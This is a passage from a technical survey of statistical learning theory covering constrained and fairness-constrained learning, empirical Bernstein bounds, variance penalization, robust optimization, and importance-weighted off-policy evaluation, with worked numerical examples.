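Fairness requirements usually involve several groups of people. A lender may have to keep the error rate at or below 5% in each of ten groups, or keep approval rates similar across them. The lender can estimate each group's error rate only from that group's cases, so each estimate uses a smaller sample. Suppose the 10,000 cases divide evenly into ten groups, and the lender fixed the rule in advance. With a failure probability of 0.5% for each group, the lender can use Bennett's inequality to certify the rule only if its measured loss is below 2.6% in every group, compared with 4.46% for a single limit on all 10,000 cases. Most of the difference comes from the smaller samples, since the measured loss in a group of 1,000 cases would have to be below 3.2% even if that group had the full 5% failure probability.

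Many training methods handle several constraints with a Lagrangian,

L(f, μ) = R₀(f) + Σ μᵢ (Rᵢ(f) − αᵢ),

where R₀ is the risk to minimize, Rᵢ is the risk that the i-th constraint limits to αᵢ, and the multipliers μᵢ are nonnegative penalties. The learner minimizes L for given multipliers. A second procedure raises the multiplier of any constraint that the current rule breaks and lowers the others, and the two steps alternate.

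Alekh Agarwal and colleagues used this approach for fair classification in 2018. For given multipliers, their problem reduces to ordinary classification with weighted cases, which existing training software can solve. The result is a randomized classifier, which makes each decision using a rule picked at random from those produced in the successive rounds. Like Cannon and colleagues, they loosen the constraints on the sample to allow for estimation error, so their guarantee is of the α + ε kind, where ε includes an allowance for stopping the optimization early.

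Andrew Cotter and colleagues improved the guarantee on the constraints in 2019 by using two datasets. The learner fits rules to a training set, while the second procedure adjusts the multipliers on separate data. If the fitted rule depends only on the training set and the multipliers, the separate data can influence it only through the multipliers. The slack then depends on the number of possible multiplier settings, not on the complexity of the rules.

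Their guarantee again allows a small excess over the limit, but α itself is attainable in this setup. Suppose one constraint has a multiplier that can take 100 values, and the separate data contain 10,000 cases. A union bound over the 100 possible rules, with Bennett's inequality for each, certifies a 5% limit if the final rule makes at most 412 errors on the separate data. The running case passes, even if the rule is a neural network with millions of parameters. The same test works for a randomized mixture of the 100 rules, because its risk is the average of theirs. The number of multiplier settings grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so the slack grows roughly with the square root of the number of constraints.

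Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro developed a general theory of constrained learning from 2020 onwards. They extended the "probably approximately correct" framework to problems with constraints and showed when Lagrangian training yields a nearly optimal rule that nearly satisfies the constraints. The method needs strong duality, which means that the Lagrangian problem with the best multipliers has the same optimal value as the original constrained problem. Convex problems have this property if some rule strictly satisfies every constraint. Neural networks and error rates make the problem nonconvex, and the theory then needs a very rich set of rules.

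Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, explain that strong duality without convexity conflicts with uniform convergence. Strong duality works best if the set of rules is closed under splicing, meaning that the learner may use one rule in one region of the inputs and a different rule elsewhere, but such a set is far too rich for uniform convergence. Earlier work settled on a single class of limited complexity, which left the guarantee with an error that more data could not remove.

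Rahimi and colleagues instead use kernel methods, whose functions can approximate any spliced rule. The learner searches only among functions up to a size limit that grows slowly with the number of samples n, for instance like n^(1/4). The class becomes rich enough for strong duality in the limit, while its Rademacher complexity still goes to zero. They use this to prove that Lagrangian training finds the optimal value.

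Finding a single rule that meets the constraints is harder. Suppose that at the best multiplier, two rules minimize the Lagrangian equally well, one with a constrained risk of 2% and the other with 8%. An equal mixture of the two would meet a 5% limit exactly, but the multiplier determines only this average, so a learner that returns one of the rules may return the one with 8%. Randomized classifiers avoid this problem by using the mixture, and splicing avoids it by using each rule on a suitable part of the inputs.

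Rahimi and colleagues define the closure–realization gap, which measures how far the constrained risks of single rules can be from the average inferred from the multipliers. If the gap is zero and the learned rules converge, in a certain technical sense, to a population solution, the constraints hold to within any chosen ε once the sample is large enough. Otherwise, the violation may persist. They construct an example where the gap is 1/4 and the learner can exceed the limit by exactly that amount, however large the sample. At best, then, the method meets a limit of α + ε, and in some problems ε can't shrink to zero.

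The required sample size also depends on the unknown distribution, and Rahimi and colleagues prove that no single size suffices for all distributions. One reason is that the multipliers can be large if no rule meets the constraints by a wide margin. With a 5% limit, this margin is at most 0.05. If the unspecified constants are 1, their explicit formula then gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ cases for learning the optimal value to within 0.01. A certificate for the trained rule must therefore come from a separate calculation.

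### Budgets and restricted treatment rules

A public agency faces a similar problem when it chooses who is eligible for a benefit, aiming to do the most good within a budget, and has to estimate both the benefit and the cost from a sample. In work first circulated in 2021, Liyang Sun showed that no statistical rule can both achieve the highest possible welfare and satisfy the budget uniformly over a wide range of distributions. Uniformly good rules exist when there is no budget constraint.

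Rigollet and Tong's two classifiers give some intuition for this. If the best policy spends exactly the whole budget, it would exceed the budget in a population where it costs slightly more, and a finite sample can't reliably distinguish the two populations. Choosing the policy in both therefore risks overspending, while avoiding it in both gives up welfare where the policy was within budget. Sun proposes a rule that weighs extra welfare against overspending. It doesn't guarantee that spending stays within the budget α, so it suits an agency that can cover a moderate overrun.

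Other restrictions limit the form of the rule. A law might require that if one applicant is eligible for job training, every applicant with a greater need is eligible too. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2026), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, ask whether a surrogate loss still leads to the best permitted rule in such cases. Standard theory justifies surrogates only if the permitted rules include one that is as good as the best rule of any kind, and a legal restriction may well exclude such a rule. Choosing whom to treat is equivalent to classification with a weight on each case, so their answer covers both problems.

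They prove that, if the restriction concerns only who receives treatment, the hinge loss is the only surrogate that always leads to the best permitted rule. This is because surrogates differ in how much weight they give to different mistakes. If 60% of cases in one group and 80% in another are positive, labelling the first group positive instead of negative reduces its error rate by 20 percentage points, while doing the same for the second reduces its error rate by 60. The hinge loss preserves this ratio of three, whereas under the exponential loss the ratio is about ten.

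This is harmless if the rule can label both groups positive. But suppose the restriction allows only one group to be labelled positive, and the first group is four times as large as the second. Labelling the first group positive then prevents more errors in total, but the exponential loss favours the second. Even the hinge loss can fail if the developer also restricts the form of the score, for example to linear functions. For monotone rules, Kitagawa and colleagues show that searching over all nondecreasing scores between −1 and 1 avoids the problem, and that this search can be done with linear programming.

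These results concern the objective and do not certify that any risk is at most α, or even α + ε. Kitagawa and colleagues take the set of permitted rules as given. This is not restrictive for a monotonicity requirement, which can be checked without data. But the set of rules that give two groups equal approval rates depends on the unknown distribution of applicants in each group. A lender who estimates those rates from a sample must again choose between loosening the requirement and tightening it.

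## Estimating the variance from the sample (2007–2019)

Bennett's inequality gives a smaller slack when the variance is low. For 0/1 losses the variance depends only on the risk, but many losses can also take values between 0 and 1. Suppose a rule outlines tumours in scans, and its loss is the share of tumour pixels it misses. An average loss of 4% could mean that the rule misses about 4% of every tumour, or that it outlines 96% of tumours perfectly and misses the rest entirely. The variance is close to zero in the first case and 0.0384 in the second. To use the smaller slack, the user has to show from the sample that the variance is low.

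An empirical Bernstein bound replaces the true variance with the sample variance and adds slack to account for the error in that estimate.

### A bound from the study of slot machines

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, proved such a bound for bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payoffs. A standard algorithm, UCB1, computes an upper confidence limit for each machine's average payoff and plays the machine with the highest limit. Its inventors had tried a version that estimated the variance of each machine's payoffs, and it did better in experiments, but they had no theory to explain why.

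For n independent losses between 0 and 1 with sample variance V̂, the new bound is

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( 2V̂x / n ) + 3x/n,

with probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ˣ. For 95% confidence, x = ln 60 ≈ 4.09. The slack in the running case is then 0.0068, so the rule passes with an upper bound of 4.7%.

The bound greatly improved the gambler's guarantees. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and one machine's average payoff is 0.01 below the best. The guarantee for UCB1 allows an expected loss of about 800 ln n from playing that machine during n rounds. If that machine's payoffs have a variance of 0.0384, Audibert and colleagues' guarantee allows about 58 ln n.

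They also prove a version that holds simultaneously for every sample size up to n, so a user can recompute the bound after each case and stop as soon as the rule passes. Its slack is larger, 0.0114 at 10,000 cases, so a rule with a measured loss of 4% at that point would fail.

### The proof for one fixed rule

Maurer and Pontil found a different proof with a slightly better constant. With probability at least 1 − δ,

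R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 2V̂ ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

They define the sample variance through pairs of cases,

V̂ = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ over i < j of (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on case i. The expected value of V̂ is exactly the true variance V. In the running case, 400 × 9,600 pairs contain one error and one correct decision, which gives V̂ = 0.0384.

The proof combines two inequalities and lets each fail with probability δ/2. One is Bennett's, which still contains the true variance. The other limits how far the true standard deviation can exceed the sample one:

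√V ≤ √V̂ + √( 2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 1) ).

This second inequality comes from a self-bounding argument. Let Z = nV̂. Replacing the loss on case k can lower Z by at most Dₖ = Σⱼ (ℓₖ − ℓⱼ)²/(n − 1), which never exceeds 1. The squares of the Dₖ sum to at most nZ/(n − 1), so a small Z is insensitive to changes in the sample. An earlier inequality by Maurer shows that such a quantity rarely falls far below its expected value. Applied to Z, it gives V − V̂ ≤ 2c√V, with c = √(ln(2/δ)/(2(n − 1))), and completing the square gives √V ≤ √V̂ + 2c.

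McDiarmid's inequality also bounds the error in V̂, but much more loosely when the variance is small. If every loss in a sample of 10,000 is 0, it bounds the true variance by 0.0136, while the self-bounding argument gives a bound of 0.0007.

Substituting the limit on √V into Bennett's inequality gives the stated bound. The error in the standard deviation contributes at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1), and Bennett's range term contributes ln(2/δ)/(3n). Their sum is at most 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

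In the running case, the variance term is 0.0053 and the range term is 0.0009, for a slack of 0.0062. The upper bound on the risk is 4.62%, so the rule passes. It could make up to 435 errors and still pass, compared with 445 when the user computes the variance from the risk. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that estimating the variance loosens the bound relatively little. It also mentions a 2013 refinement by Gao and Zhou that replaces n − 1 with n in the last term, a negligible change at this sample size.

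The advantage is much larger for graded losses. If the tumour rule's loss has a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the slack at 10,000 cases is 0.0011, and about 950 cases are enough to certify the rule. Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000 whatever the variance. But for a 0/1 loss, Hoeffding's slack is smaller if the measured loss is above about 23% at 10,000 cases, or if the measured loss is 4% and there are fewer than about 160 cases.

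### Many rules and infinite classes

For a list of N rules fixed in advance, a union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2N/δ). With 1,000 rules, the slack for a measured loss of 4% is 0.0115, about half the 0.0223 from Hoeffding's inequality. The running case fails narrowly, since a rule can make at most 386 errors and still pass. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) applies this method to a grid of thresholds, using the largest sample standard deviation on the grid. The paper notes that the result bounds every threshold's error but does not by itself prove that a calibration rule using it keeps the expected risk at the limit.

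For infinite classes, Maurer and Pontil prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 18V̂(f) ln(M/δ) / n ) + 15 ln(M/δ) / (n − 1),

provided n is at least 16. Here M is 10 times a covering number. This is the number of loss patterns needed on any 2n cases so that every rule's losses come within 1/n of one pattern on every case. For 0/1 losses it is at most the growth function Π(2n), which Sauer's lemma bounds.

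The proof uses a ghost sample, but the standard deviation complicates the comparison because it is not an average of independent terms. Maurer and Pontil therefore compare two upper bounds. The smaller, Φ, is the bound for a fixed rule with t in place of ln(2/δ). The larger, Ψ, adds √(18V̂t/n) + 11t/(n − 1) to the measured loss.

Suppose some rule's true risk exceeds the value of Ψ computed on the real sample. Then the value of Φ computed on an independent ghost sample exceeds that rule's true risk with probability at least one half. The chance that such a rule exists is therefore at most twice the chance that, for some rule, Φ on the ghost sample exceeds Ψ on the real one. The proof then uses coin tosses to decide which real and ghost cases to swap, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did.

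Maurer and Pontil fix the 2n cases and place a threshold between the two bounds for each rule. The threshold's variance term is √(8Wt/n), where W is the expected sample variance over the coin tosses. By Bennett's inequality and the inequalities for the standard deviation, the probability that Φ rises above this threshold or Ψ falls below it is at most 5e⁻ᵗ. The 18 comes from this step because the gap between the threshold and Ψ must cover two deviations, whose coefficients add up to √2 + √8 = √18. With a union bound over the covering patterns and the earlier factor of two, the failure probability is at most 10 times the covering number times e⁻ᵗ. Replacing each rule's losses with a nearby pattern then raises the constant from 11 to 15.

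The table gives the slack for a measured 0/1 loss of 4% on 10,000 cases and the number of cases needed to reduce the slack to one percentage point.

| Candidates | Variance term | Range term | Slack | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule | 0.0053 | 0.0009 | 0.0062 | 4,400 |
| 1,000 rules | 0.0090 | 0.0025 | 0.0115 | 12,600 |
| VC dimension 10 | 0.079 | 0.137 | 0.22 | 1.4 million |

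For VC dimension 10, the range term alone is almost three times the limit on the risk. Since 0/1 losses need no rounding to a nearby pattern, the constant 11 would be enough, but the slack would still be 0.18. The relative-deviation bound gives a slack of 0.060 for the same class.

The range term is proportional to ln(M/δ), while the variance term grows only with its square root. Low variance therefore helps only once the sample is large compared with the logarithm of the number of patterns. At a measured loss of 4%, the variance term exceeds the range term above about 260 cases for one rule, 750 for 1,000 rules and 34,000 for VC dimension 10. With fewer cases, a rule with zero variance would still have more than half as much slack.

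*On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) reduces the leading constant from 18 to 2 with a bound that uses the true variance, but the constant in its range term is 62 for losses between −1 and 1. In the running case with VC dimension 10, the range term would be about 0.26. The smaller leading constant helps in larger samples, and about 670,000 cases would be enough to certify a 4% loss. The version with the sample variance is still used as a step in longer proofs. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) applies it to a pair of functions that depends on the training sample, where a bound for a fixed pair would not be valid.

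Maurer and Pontil also suggest applying the fixed-rule bound to compressed rules, which depend on only k of the cases. Both the measured loss and the sample variance then come from the remaining cases. For k = 10 in the running case, the slack is 0.044, compared with 0.063 from Hoeffding's inequality, but a rule with a measured loss of 4% still fails.

### Penalizing variance during training

A learner that needs a certificate can choose the rule with the lowest upper bound instead of the lowest measured loss. Maurer and Pontil call this sample variance penalization. It picks the rule that minimizes

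R̂(f) + λ √( V̂(f)/n ),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary empirical risk minimization.

Suppose two of 1,000 candidate rules are tested on 10,000 cases. The first has a 0/1 loss measured at 4.0%, and the second has a graded loss measured at 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The upper bound is 5.15% for the first rule and 4.98% for the second, so only the second meets the 5% limit. Choosing the rule with the lowest measured loss would select the first, which can't be certified.

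In the running case, where every loss is 0 or 1, the penalty does not change which rule is chosen among those that err on fewer than half of the cases. The sample variance of such a loss increases with the measured loss until the measured loss reaches one half, so the one of these rules with the lowest measured loss also has the lowest penalized loss.

The variance penalty counteracts the winner's curse, which is worse for high-variance rules. The measured loss of such a rule is as likely to be too high as too low, but choosing the rule with the lowest measured loss favors rules whose loss was measured too low.

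Maurer and Pontil bound the excess risk over any fixed rule f* in the class. With λ = √(18 ln(3M/δ)) and probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

√( 32V(f*) ln(3M/δ) / n ) + 22 ln(3M/δ) / (n − 1).

The proof starts from the uniform bound on the chosen rule's risk. Because the learner minimized the penalized loss, replacing the chosen rule with the best rule, f*, can only raise that bound. Bennett's inequality and the bound on the standard deviation then bound the measured quantities for f* in terms of the true ones. Only the variance of f* appears in the result. If that variance is zero and the class is finite, the excess risk is of order 1/n, without the condition linking variance to excess risk that localization needed.

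A class of two rules shows that ordinary minimization can't always match this. Rule A always has a loss of 1/2, and rule B has a loss of 0 or 1, with a mean of 1/2 + ε. Ordinary minimization wrongly picks B whenever B's average loss on the sample is below 1/2. This average has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), so if ε equals that, minimization picks B on about 16% of samples, however large n is. Its worst-case excess risk over ε therefore can't shrink faster than 1/√n.

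At 10,000 cases, ε is 0.005. For a 5% failure probability, the union bound over two rules gives λ = 2.96 and a penalty of about 0.015 for rule B. The penalized learner then picks B in about 4 of every 100,000 samples.

To test the method on a larger class, Maurer and Pontil simulated 500 rules. Each rule's loss took one of two equally likely values, a − b or a + b, with a drawn between 1/4 and 3/4 and b between 0 and 1/4, separately for each rule. They compared penalization at λ = 2.5 with ordinary minimization on samples of 10 to 500 cases. Averaged over 10,000 randomly generated distributions, the excess risk was consistently lower with penalization, but they note that the gain was small compared with the best rules' risk of about 1/4.

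Regression has a similar problem. Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, note that minimizing squared error can leave an average error of order 1/√n in the predicted means when order 1/n is achievable, even if the class of predictors contains the true regression function. They analyze a method that compares each predictor with every rival by measuring how far the outcomes tend to fall on the rival's side. The method picks the predictor with the weakest evidence against it, and its error is smaller when the outcomes have low variance. When the true function is outside the class, the method's error is at most three times the best achievable in the class, plus an estimation term. They prove that no method restricted to the class can guarantee a smaller factor for all distributions.

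### When good rules vary more

The penalty does harm when the better rule has the higher variance. If B had a mean loss of 0.49 in the two-rule example, it would be better than A. With 10,000 cases, ordinary minimization would then wrongly pick A on about 2% of samples. The penalized learner would pick A on about 83%, because B's advantage of 0.01 is usually too small to offset its penalty of 0.015.

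Maurer and Pontil consider this situation somewhat unnatural. They argue that when noise comes from many independent sources, the loss of the best rule should stay close to its mean. That argument suits a loss that averages many small effects, such as the share of pixels missed in a large image, but is less convincing for rare, severe failures. A treatment policy that helps almost everyone and seriously harms a few may have a lower average loss than one that is mediocre for everyone, yet the penalty would count against it. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. If the aim is to certify the average loss, the harmful policy is in fact harder to certify.

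A search for the lowest penalized loss can also get stuck in a local minimum, because the loss's standard deviation usually isn't convex in the model's parameters, even when the loss is. *Empirical Bernstein Boosting* (Shivaswamy and Jebara, 2010) built the penalty into a form of boosting, which combines many simple classifiers. The algorithm is as easy to implement as AdaBoost, the standard boosting method, and performed significantly better on many datasets. But it applies only to classification-like problems and may not find the global minimum.

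### A convex version

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, replace the penalty with a worst case over weights on the sample. Ordinary training gives each case a weight of 1/n. Their learner minimizes the robust risk, which is the largest weighted average loss, Σ pᵢℓᵢ, over all nonnegative weights pᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy

Σ (npᵢ − 1)² ≤ 2ρ.

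The number ρ limits how far the weights can differ from equal weights. If the loss is convex, its weighted average is convex for any fixed weights. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so the whole problem is convex.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the robust risk is at most

R̂(f) + √( 2ρV̂(f)/n ),

where V̂ now has the divisor n² instead of n(n − 1). The two are equal if the weights that attain the maximum are all nonnegative, which holds when the losses vary enough. These weights increase in a straight line with the loss. In the running case with ρ = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, they give each error 12% more weight and each correct decision 0.5% less. The robust risk is 4.48%, which is the measured loss plus Bennett's variance term.

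This method is a form of distributionally robust optimization, which protects a decision against a range of distributions close to the observed one. To train a model, Duchi and Namkoong repeatedly compute the worst-case weights and take a gradient step on the reweighted loss. Finding the weights takes little more time than sorting the cases by their loss.

Their guarantee has the same form as an empirical Bernstein bound. For losses between 0 and 1 and ρ = 9t, every rule's true risk is at most its robust risk plus 11ρ/(3n) and a small term for the covering approximation. The failure probability is at most 2(3N + 1)e⁻ᵗ, where N is a covering number on 2n cases. The risk of the learned rule is also at most

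min over f in F of [ R(f) + 2√( 2ρV(f)/n ) ] + 19ρ/(3n),

apart from the covering term. As with the original penalty, a good rule with low variance is enough for a fast rate.

The constants are too large to certify the running case. For VC dimension 10, t is about 91 and ρ is about 817. The robust risk exceeds the measured loss by 0.08 and the range term adds 0.30, for a total slack of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the non-convex version. The 0/1 loss is also not convex, so in practice the learner has to use a surrogate, with the drawbacks described for Neyman–Pearson classification.

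Duchi and Namkoong give their own example, which they admit is contrived, where the excess risk of ordinary minimization shrinks no faster than 1/√n. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that equals 0 with probability 1/√n and is otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best estimate is 0, where their loss has no variance. But a chance imbalance between the −1s and the 1s often outweighs the few zeros. With 10,000 cases, ordinary minimization picks −1 or 1 on at least 30% of samples, with an excess risk of at least 0.01. The robust method's excess risk is at most 45 ln n / n with high probability. This bound is 0.041 at 10,000 cases and falls below 1/√n only beyond about 330,000.

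In smooth problems, the robust solution moves away from the best parameters if the standard deviation of the loss changes quickly near them, which adds risk of order ρ/n. In linear regression with normal noise and a correct model, the standard deviation has zero slope at the best parameters, so the method adds no risk in the limit.

Their experiments used a simulation and real classification tasks. One of these tasks was to predict whether an HIV enzyme cuts a given protein fragment, with 6,590 examples, of which 1,360 were cut. The table compares average error rates on held-out data over 50 random splits.

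| Training method | All fragments | Cut fragments | Uncut fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.4% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Robust, ρ = 100 | 5.9% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| Robust, ρ = 10,000 | 5.7% | 14.7% | 3.3% |

Most of the improvement was on the rarer class, where ordinary training leaves large losses that contribute much of the variance. At ρ = 10,000 the error rate fell, but the average logistic loss on held-out data rose from 0.17 to 0.30, and Duchi and Namkoong could not explain this. The best error rate also came with a ρ far too large for the theory to be useful. With about 5,900 training cases, 11ρ/(3n) is more than six times the largest possible loss, so the certificate is vacuous.

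The other task was to assign categories to about 800,000 Reuters news articles. For economics, the rarest category, the share of relevant articles found rose from 68% to 77% at ρ = 100,000, while the share of assigned labels that were correct fell from 89% to 87%. At ρ = 1,000,000, the share of correct labels fell to 75%. These results support using robust training to improve accuracy on rare classes, but they are much weaker evidence for using it in certification. In the simulation, the upper bound held in every trial, although the setting allowed it to fail in 5% of them, which suggests that the bound is conservative.

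### Smaller constants

Later work tries to make the fixed-rule bound sharp. A bound is sharp if, as n grows, its slack multiplied by √n approaches √(2V ln(1/δ)), the limit for Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. Maurer and Pontil's bound is not sharp because it contains ln(2/δ) rather than ln(1/δ), which makes the variance term 11% too large at δ = 5%.

The 2 comes from dividing δ equally between the two inequalities. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Wang and Ramdas, 2024) instead assigns only δ/n to the variance inequality and the rest to the mean inequality. This widens the margin on the variance estimate, but the wider margin affects only a term that shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. At 10,000 cases, the slack falls only from 0.0062 to 0.0061. At a million cases, it is 3% above the slack with a known variance, compared with 13% for the equal division.

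For a given sample size, other changes reduce the slack more. Maurer and Pontil use a loose inequality for square roots to simplify the upper bound on √V. Keeping the exact solution, c + √(V̂ + c²), reduces the slack in the running case to 0.0058. Also giving 90% of δ to the mean and 10% to the variance reduces it to 0.0054. For 1,000 rules, both changes together reduce the slack from 0.0115 to 0.0103, which is still slightly too large to certify a measured loss of 4%.

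Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025) tighten the bound on the variance itself in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*. They estimate from the sample how much the squared deviations from the mean vary, whereas the self-bounding argument in effect uses the worst case. In large samples, their margin for the variance is less than half of Maurer and Pontil's for a 0/1 loss with a 4% error rate, and just over an eighth of it for a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their bounds also hold when cases arrive one at a time and depend on earlier ones, provided the mean and variance given the past stay constant.

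A better variance estimate can improve a certificate only up to a point, since Bennett's slack in the running case would be 0.0049 even with a known variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use a betting method that does not estimate the variance in a separate step. According to *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (2025), they were the first to prove that an empirical Bernstein bound is sharp. Wang and Ramdas report that this bound remains tighter in practice than the Maurer–Pontil bound with the uneven division of δ.

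Sharp bounds now also exist for averages of random matrices, which arise when estimating the covariances of several quantities. The matrix bound grows with the logarithm of the dimension. *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) extends the approach to operators, which can have infinitely many dimensions, and obtains a smaller bound when the variance is unevenly spread across directions.

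## Certifying policies from data collected by other policies (2010 onwards)

The bounds so far require knowing the loss that a rule would have had on every sampled case. This is easy to find for a classifier, because anyone who knows the right label can score any decision, but harder for a policy that acts on the world. A hospital can record how patients fared on the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared on another, so its records don't directly give the risk of a policy that treats patients differently.

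The records can still give an unbiased estimate if the old policy chose its actions partly at random. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that this logging policy chose action a for case x, and let π(a|x) be the probability that the new policy would choose it. Importance weighting multiplies each logged loss ℓᵢ by the weight wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ) and estimates the new policy's risk as

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ.

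An action that the new policy π would choose twice as often as the logging policy π₀ therefore counts double. Averaging over the logging policy's choices cancels π₀ and leaves the expected loss under π. This method requires a log that records the logging policy's probabilities, and it gives no information about actions that policy never took.

The weights increase the range and variance of the losses. Suppose a new policy always picks a treatment that the logging policy gave to each patient with probability 0.05. About 500 of the 10,000 logged patients received the treatment the new policy would pick. Each of them has a weight of 20, and the others have a weight of 0. If 20 of the 500 had a bad outcome, the estimated risk is 20 × 20/10,000 = 4%, as in the running case. But a single weighted loss can now be as large as 20, and its variance is 20 × 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.80, compared with 0.0384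 before. Hoeffding's slack rises to 0.245. The Bernstein-type slack, computed with Bennett's inequality, rises to 0.024, so the upper bound is 6.4% and the policy fails.

The table repeats the calculation for other logging probabilities. The last column gives the number of logged cases needed to reduce the Bernstein-type slack to one percentage point.

| Logging probability | Weight | Hoeffding slack | Bernstein-type slack | Cases needed |
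|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 5,100 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.061 | 0.011 | 12,900 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.245 | 0.024 | 52,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.22 | 0.059 | 259,000 |

With Bernstein-type bounds, the required sample size grows in proportion to the weight. This makes sense, because 52,000 logged cases include only about 2,600 patients who received the treatment. With Hoeffding's inequality, the required sample size grows with the square of the weight, and a weight of 20 would require 6 million cases. If the user has to estimate the variance from the log, Maurer and Pontil's bound gives a slack of 0.041, of which 0.017 comes from the range term.

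### Bounds that depend on the spread of the weights

In 2010, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the average squared weight, d₂ = E[w²], largely determines how well importance weighting works. (Its logarithm is a Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.) If no weight exceeds M, then for one fixed rule, with probability at least 1 − δ,

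R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 2d₂ ln(1/δ) / n ) + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3n).

In the running case d₂ is 400 × 0.05 = 20, and the slack is 0.113. This is less than half of Hoeffding's slack but almost five times the Bernstein-type slack above, because d₂ depends only on the weights, so the slack has to cover even a policy that fails on every case. Cortes and colleagues also prove a version that takes the risk into account. This version can bound the average squared weighted loss by M times the risk, which here is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 and equals the exact value.

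With a union bound over 1,000 policies, the slack under the simpler bound is 0.21. They also prove that some dependence on d₂ is unavoidable. If the class contains a rule that always fails, the largest estimation error is at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)), or 0.022 in the running case, with some fixed positive probability. The estimated risk of such a rule is the average weight, which depends on how many patients happened to receive the treatment. That number typically varies by about 22 on either side of 500.

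The same method can correct for a change in the population. Each case's weight is then its density in the new population divided by its density in the old one. These weights often have no upper limit, as when both populations are normal with the same standard deviation but different means. For normal distributions, d₂ is finite only if the old standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the new one.

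Cortes and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data of this kind. When the old standard deviation was 0.75 times the new one, the error fell quickly as the sample grew. When it was 0.3 times the new one, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training cases. In such samples, a handful of extreme cases have most of the total weight and largely determine the learned classifier.

They also prove a uniform bound that requires only that d₂ be finite, but its slack shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). For a class as rich as one of VC dimension 10, the slack in the running case is 1.8, so the bound is vacuous. Certifying a measured loss of 4% would take about 28 billion cases.

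For a single fixed policy, a robust estimate of the mean does better. The median of means, described earlier for unbounded losses, can use 25 blocks of 400 cases here. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average is within two standard errors of the true risk with probability at least three quarters, so the median is within that distance with more than 95% confidence. With a variance of 0.80, the slack is 0.089. This is worse than the Bernstein-type slack of 0.024 for a weight of 20, but it would stay the same even if a few weights were enormous, provided the variance was still 0.80. The log is weak evidence for such a limit on the variance, because it may contain none of the rare extreme weights.

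### Clipping and normalizing the weights

A more common remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above some M with M. This limits the range but biases the estimate. With losses between 0 and 1, clipping can only lower the estimated risk, so a policy that violates the constraint may appear to meet it. In the running case, clipping at 10 would halve the estimate to 2%, and a policy with a true risk of 9% would typically appear to have a risk of 4.5%. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that a policy that avoids every logged action would get an estimated risk of 0, with no variance.

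They first subtract the largest possible loss from every loss, so that losses lie between −1 and 0. Clipping can then only raise the estimate, so an upper bound on the clipped risk is also an upper bound on the true risk. In effect, the method counts the weight that clipping removes as failures by the new policy. On average, this raises the estimated risk by at most the probability that the new policy takes an action whose weight exceeds M. In the running example, where every decision has a weight of 20, clipping at 10 raises the estimate from 4% to 52%.

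Clipping can also remove useful information. When Cortes and colleagues capped the largest 1% of the weights in their experiment, the classifier got worse, and milder caps made no difference. Replacing each weight with the average of similar-sized weights worked better and reached a low error faster than ordinary importance weighting. They expect capping to help more when the large weights come from estimation errors than when those weights are correct.

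Subtracting 1 from every loss increases the slack even without clipping. The nonzero terms in the sum now come from the 480 patients with good outcomes instead of the 20 with bad ones. The variance of a weighted loss rises from 0.80 to 18.3 and the Bernstein-type slack from 0.024 to 0.107, although the policy and the log are the same. Most of this noise comes from chance variation in how many patients received the treatment.

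Self-normalization removes that noise by dividing the weighted sum by the total weight instead of by n. In the running case, the estimate becomes 20/500, the failure rate among patients who received the treatment. Subtracting a constant from every loss now lowers the estimate by that constant. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, point out that the conventional estimator has a severe problem when a learner searches a rich class, because the learner can lower its estimated risk by finding policies with an unusually large total weight on the logged actions, whatever the outcomes were. In their experiments on assigning several labels to each example, the self-normalized version consistently did better.

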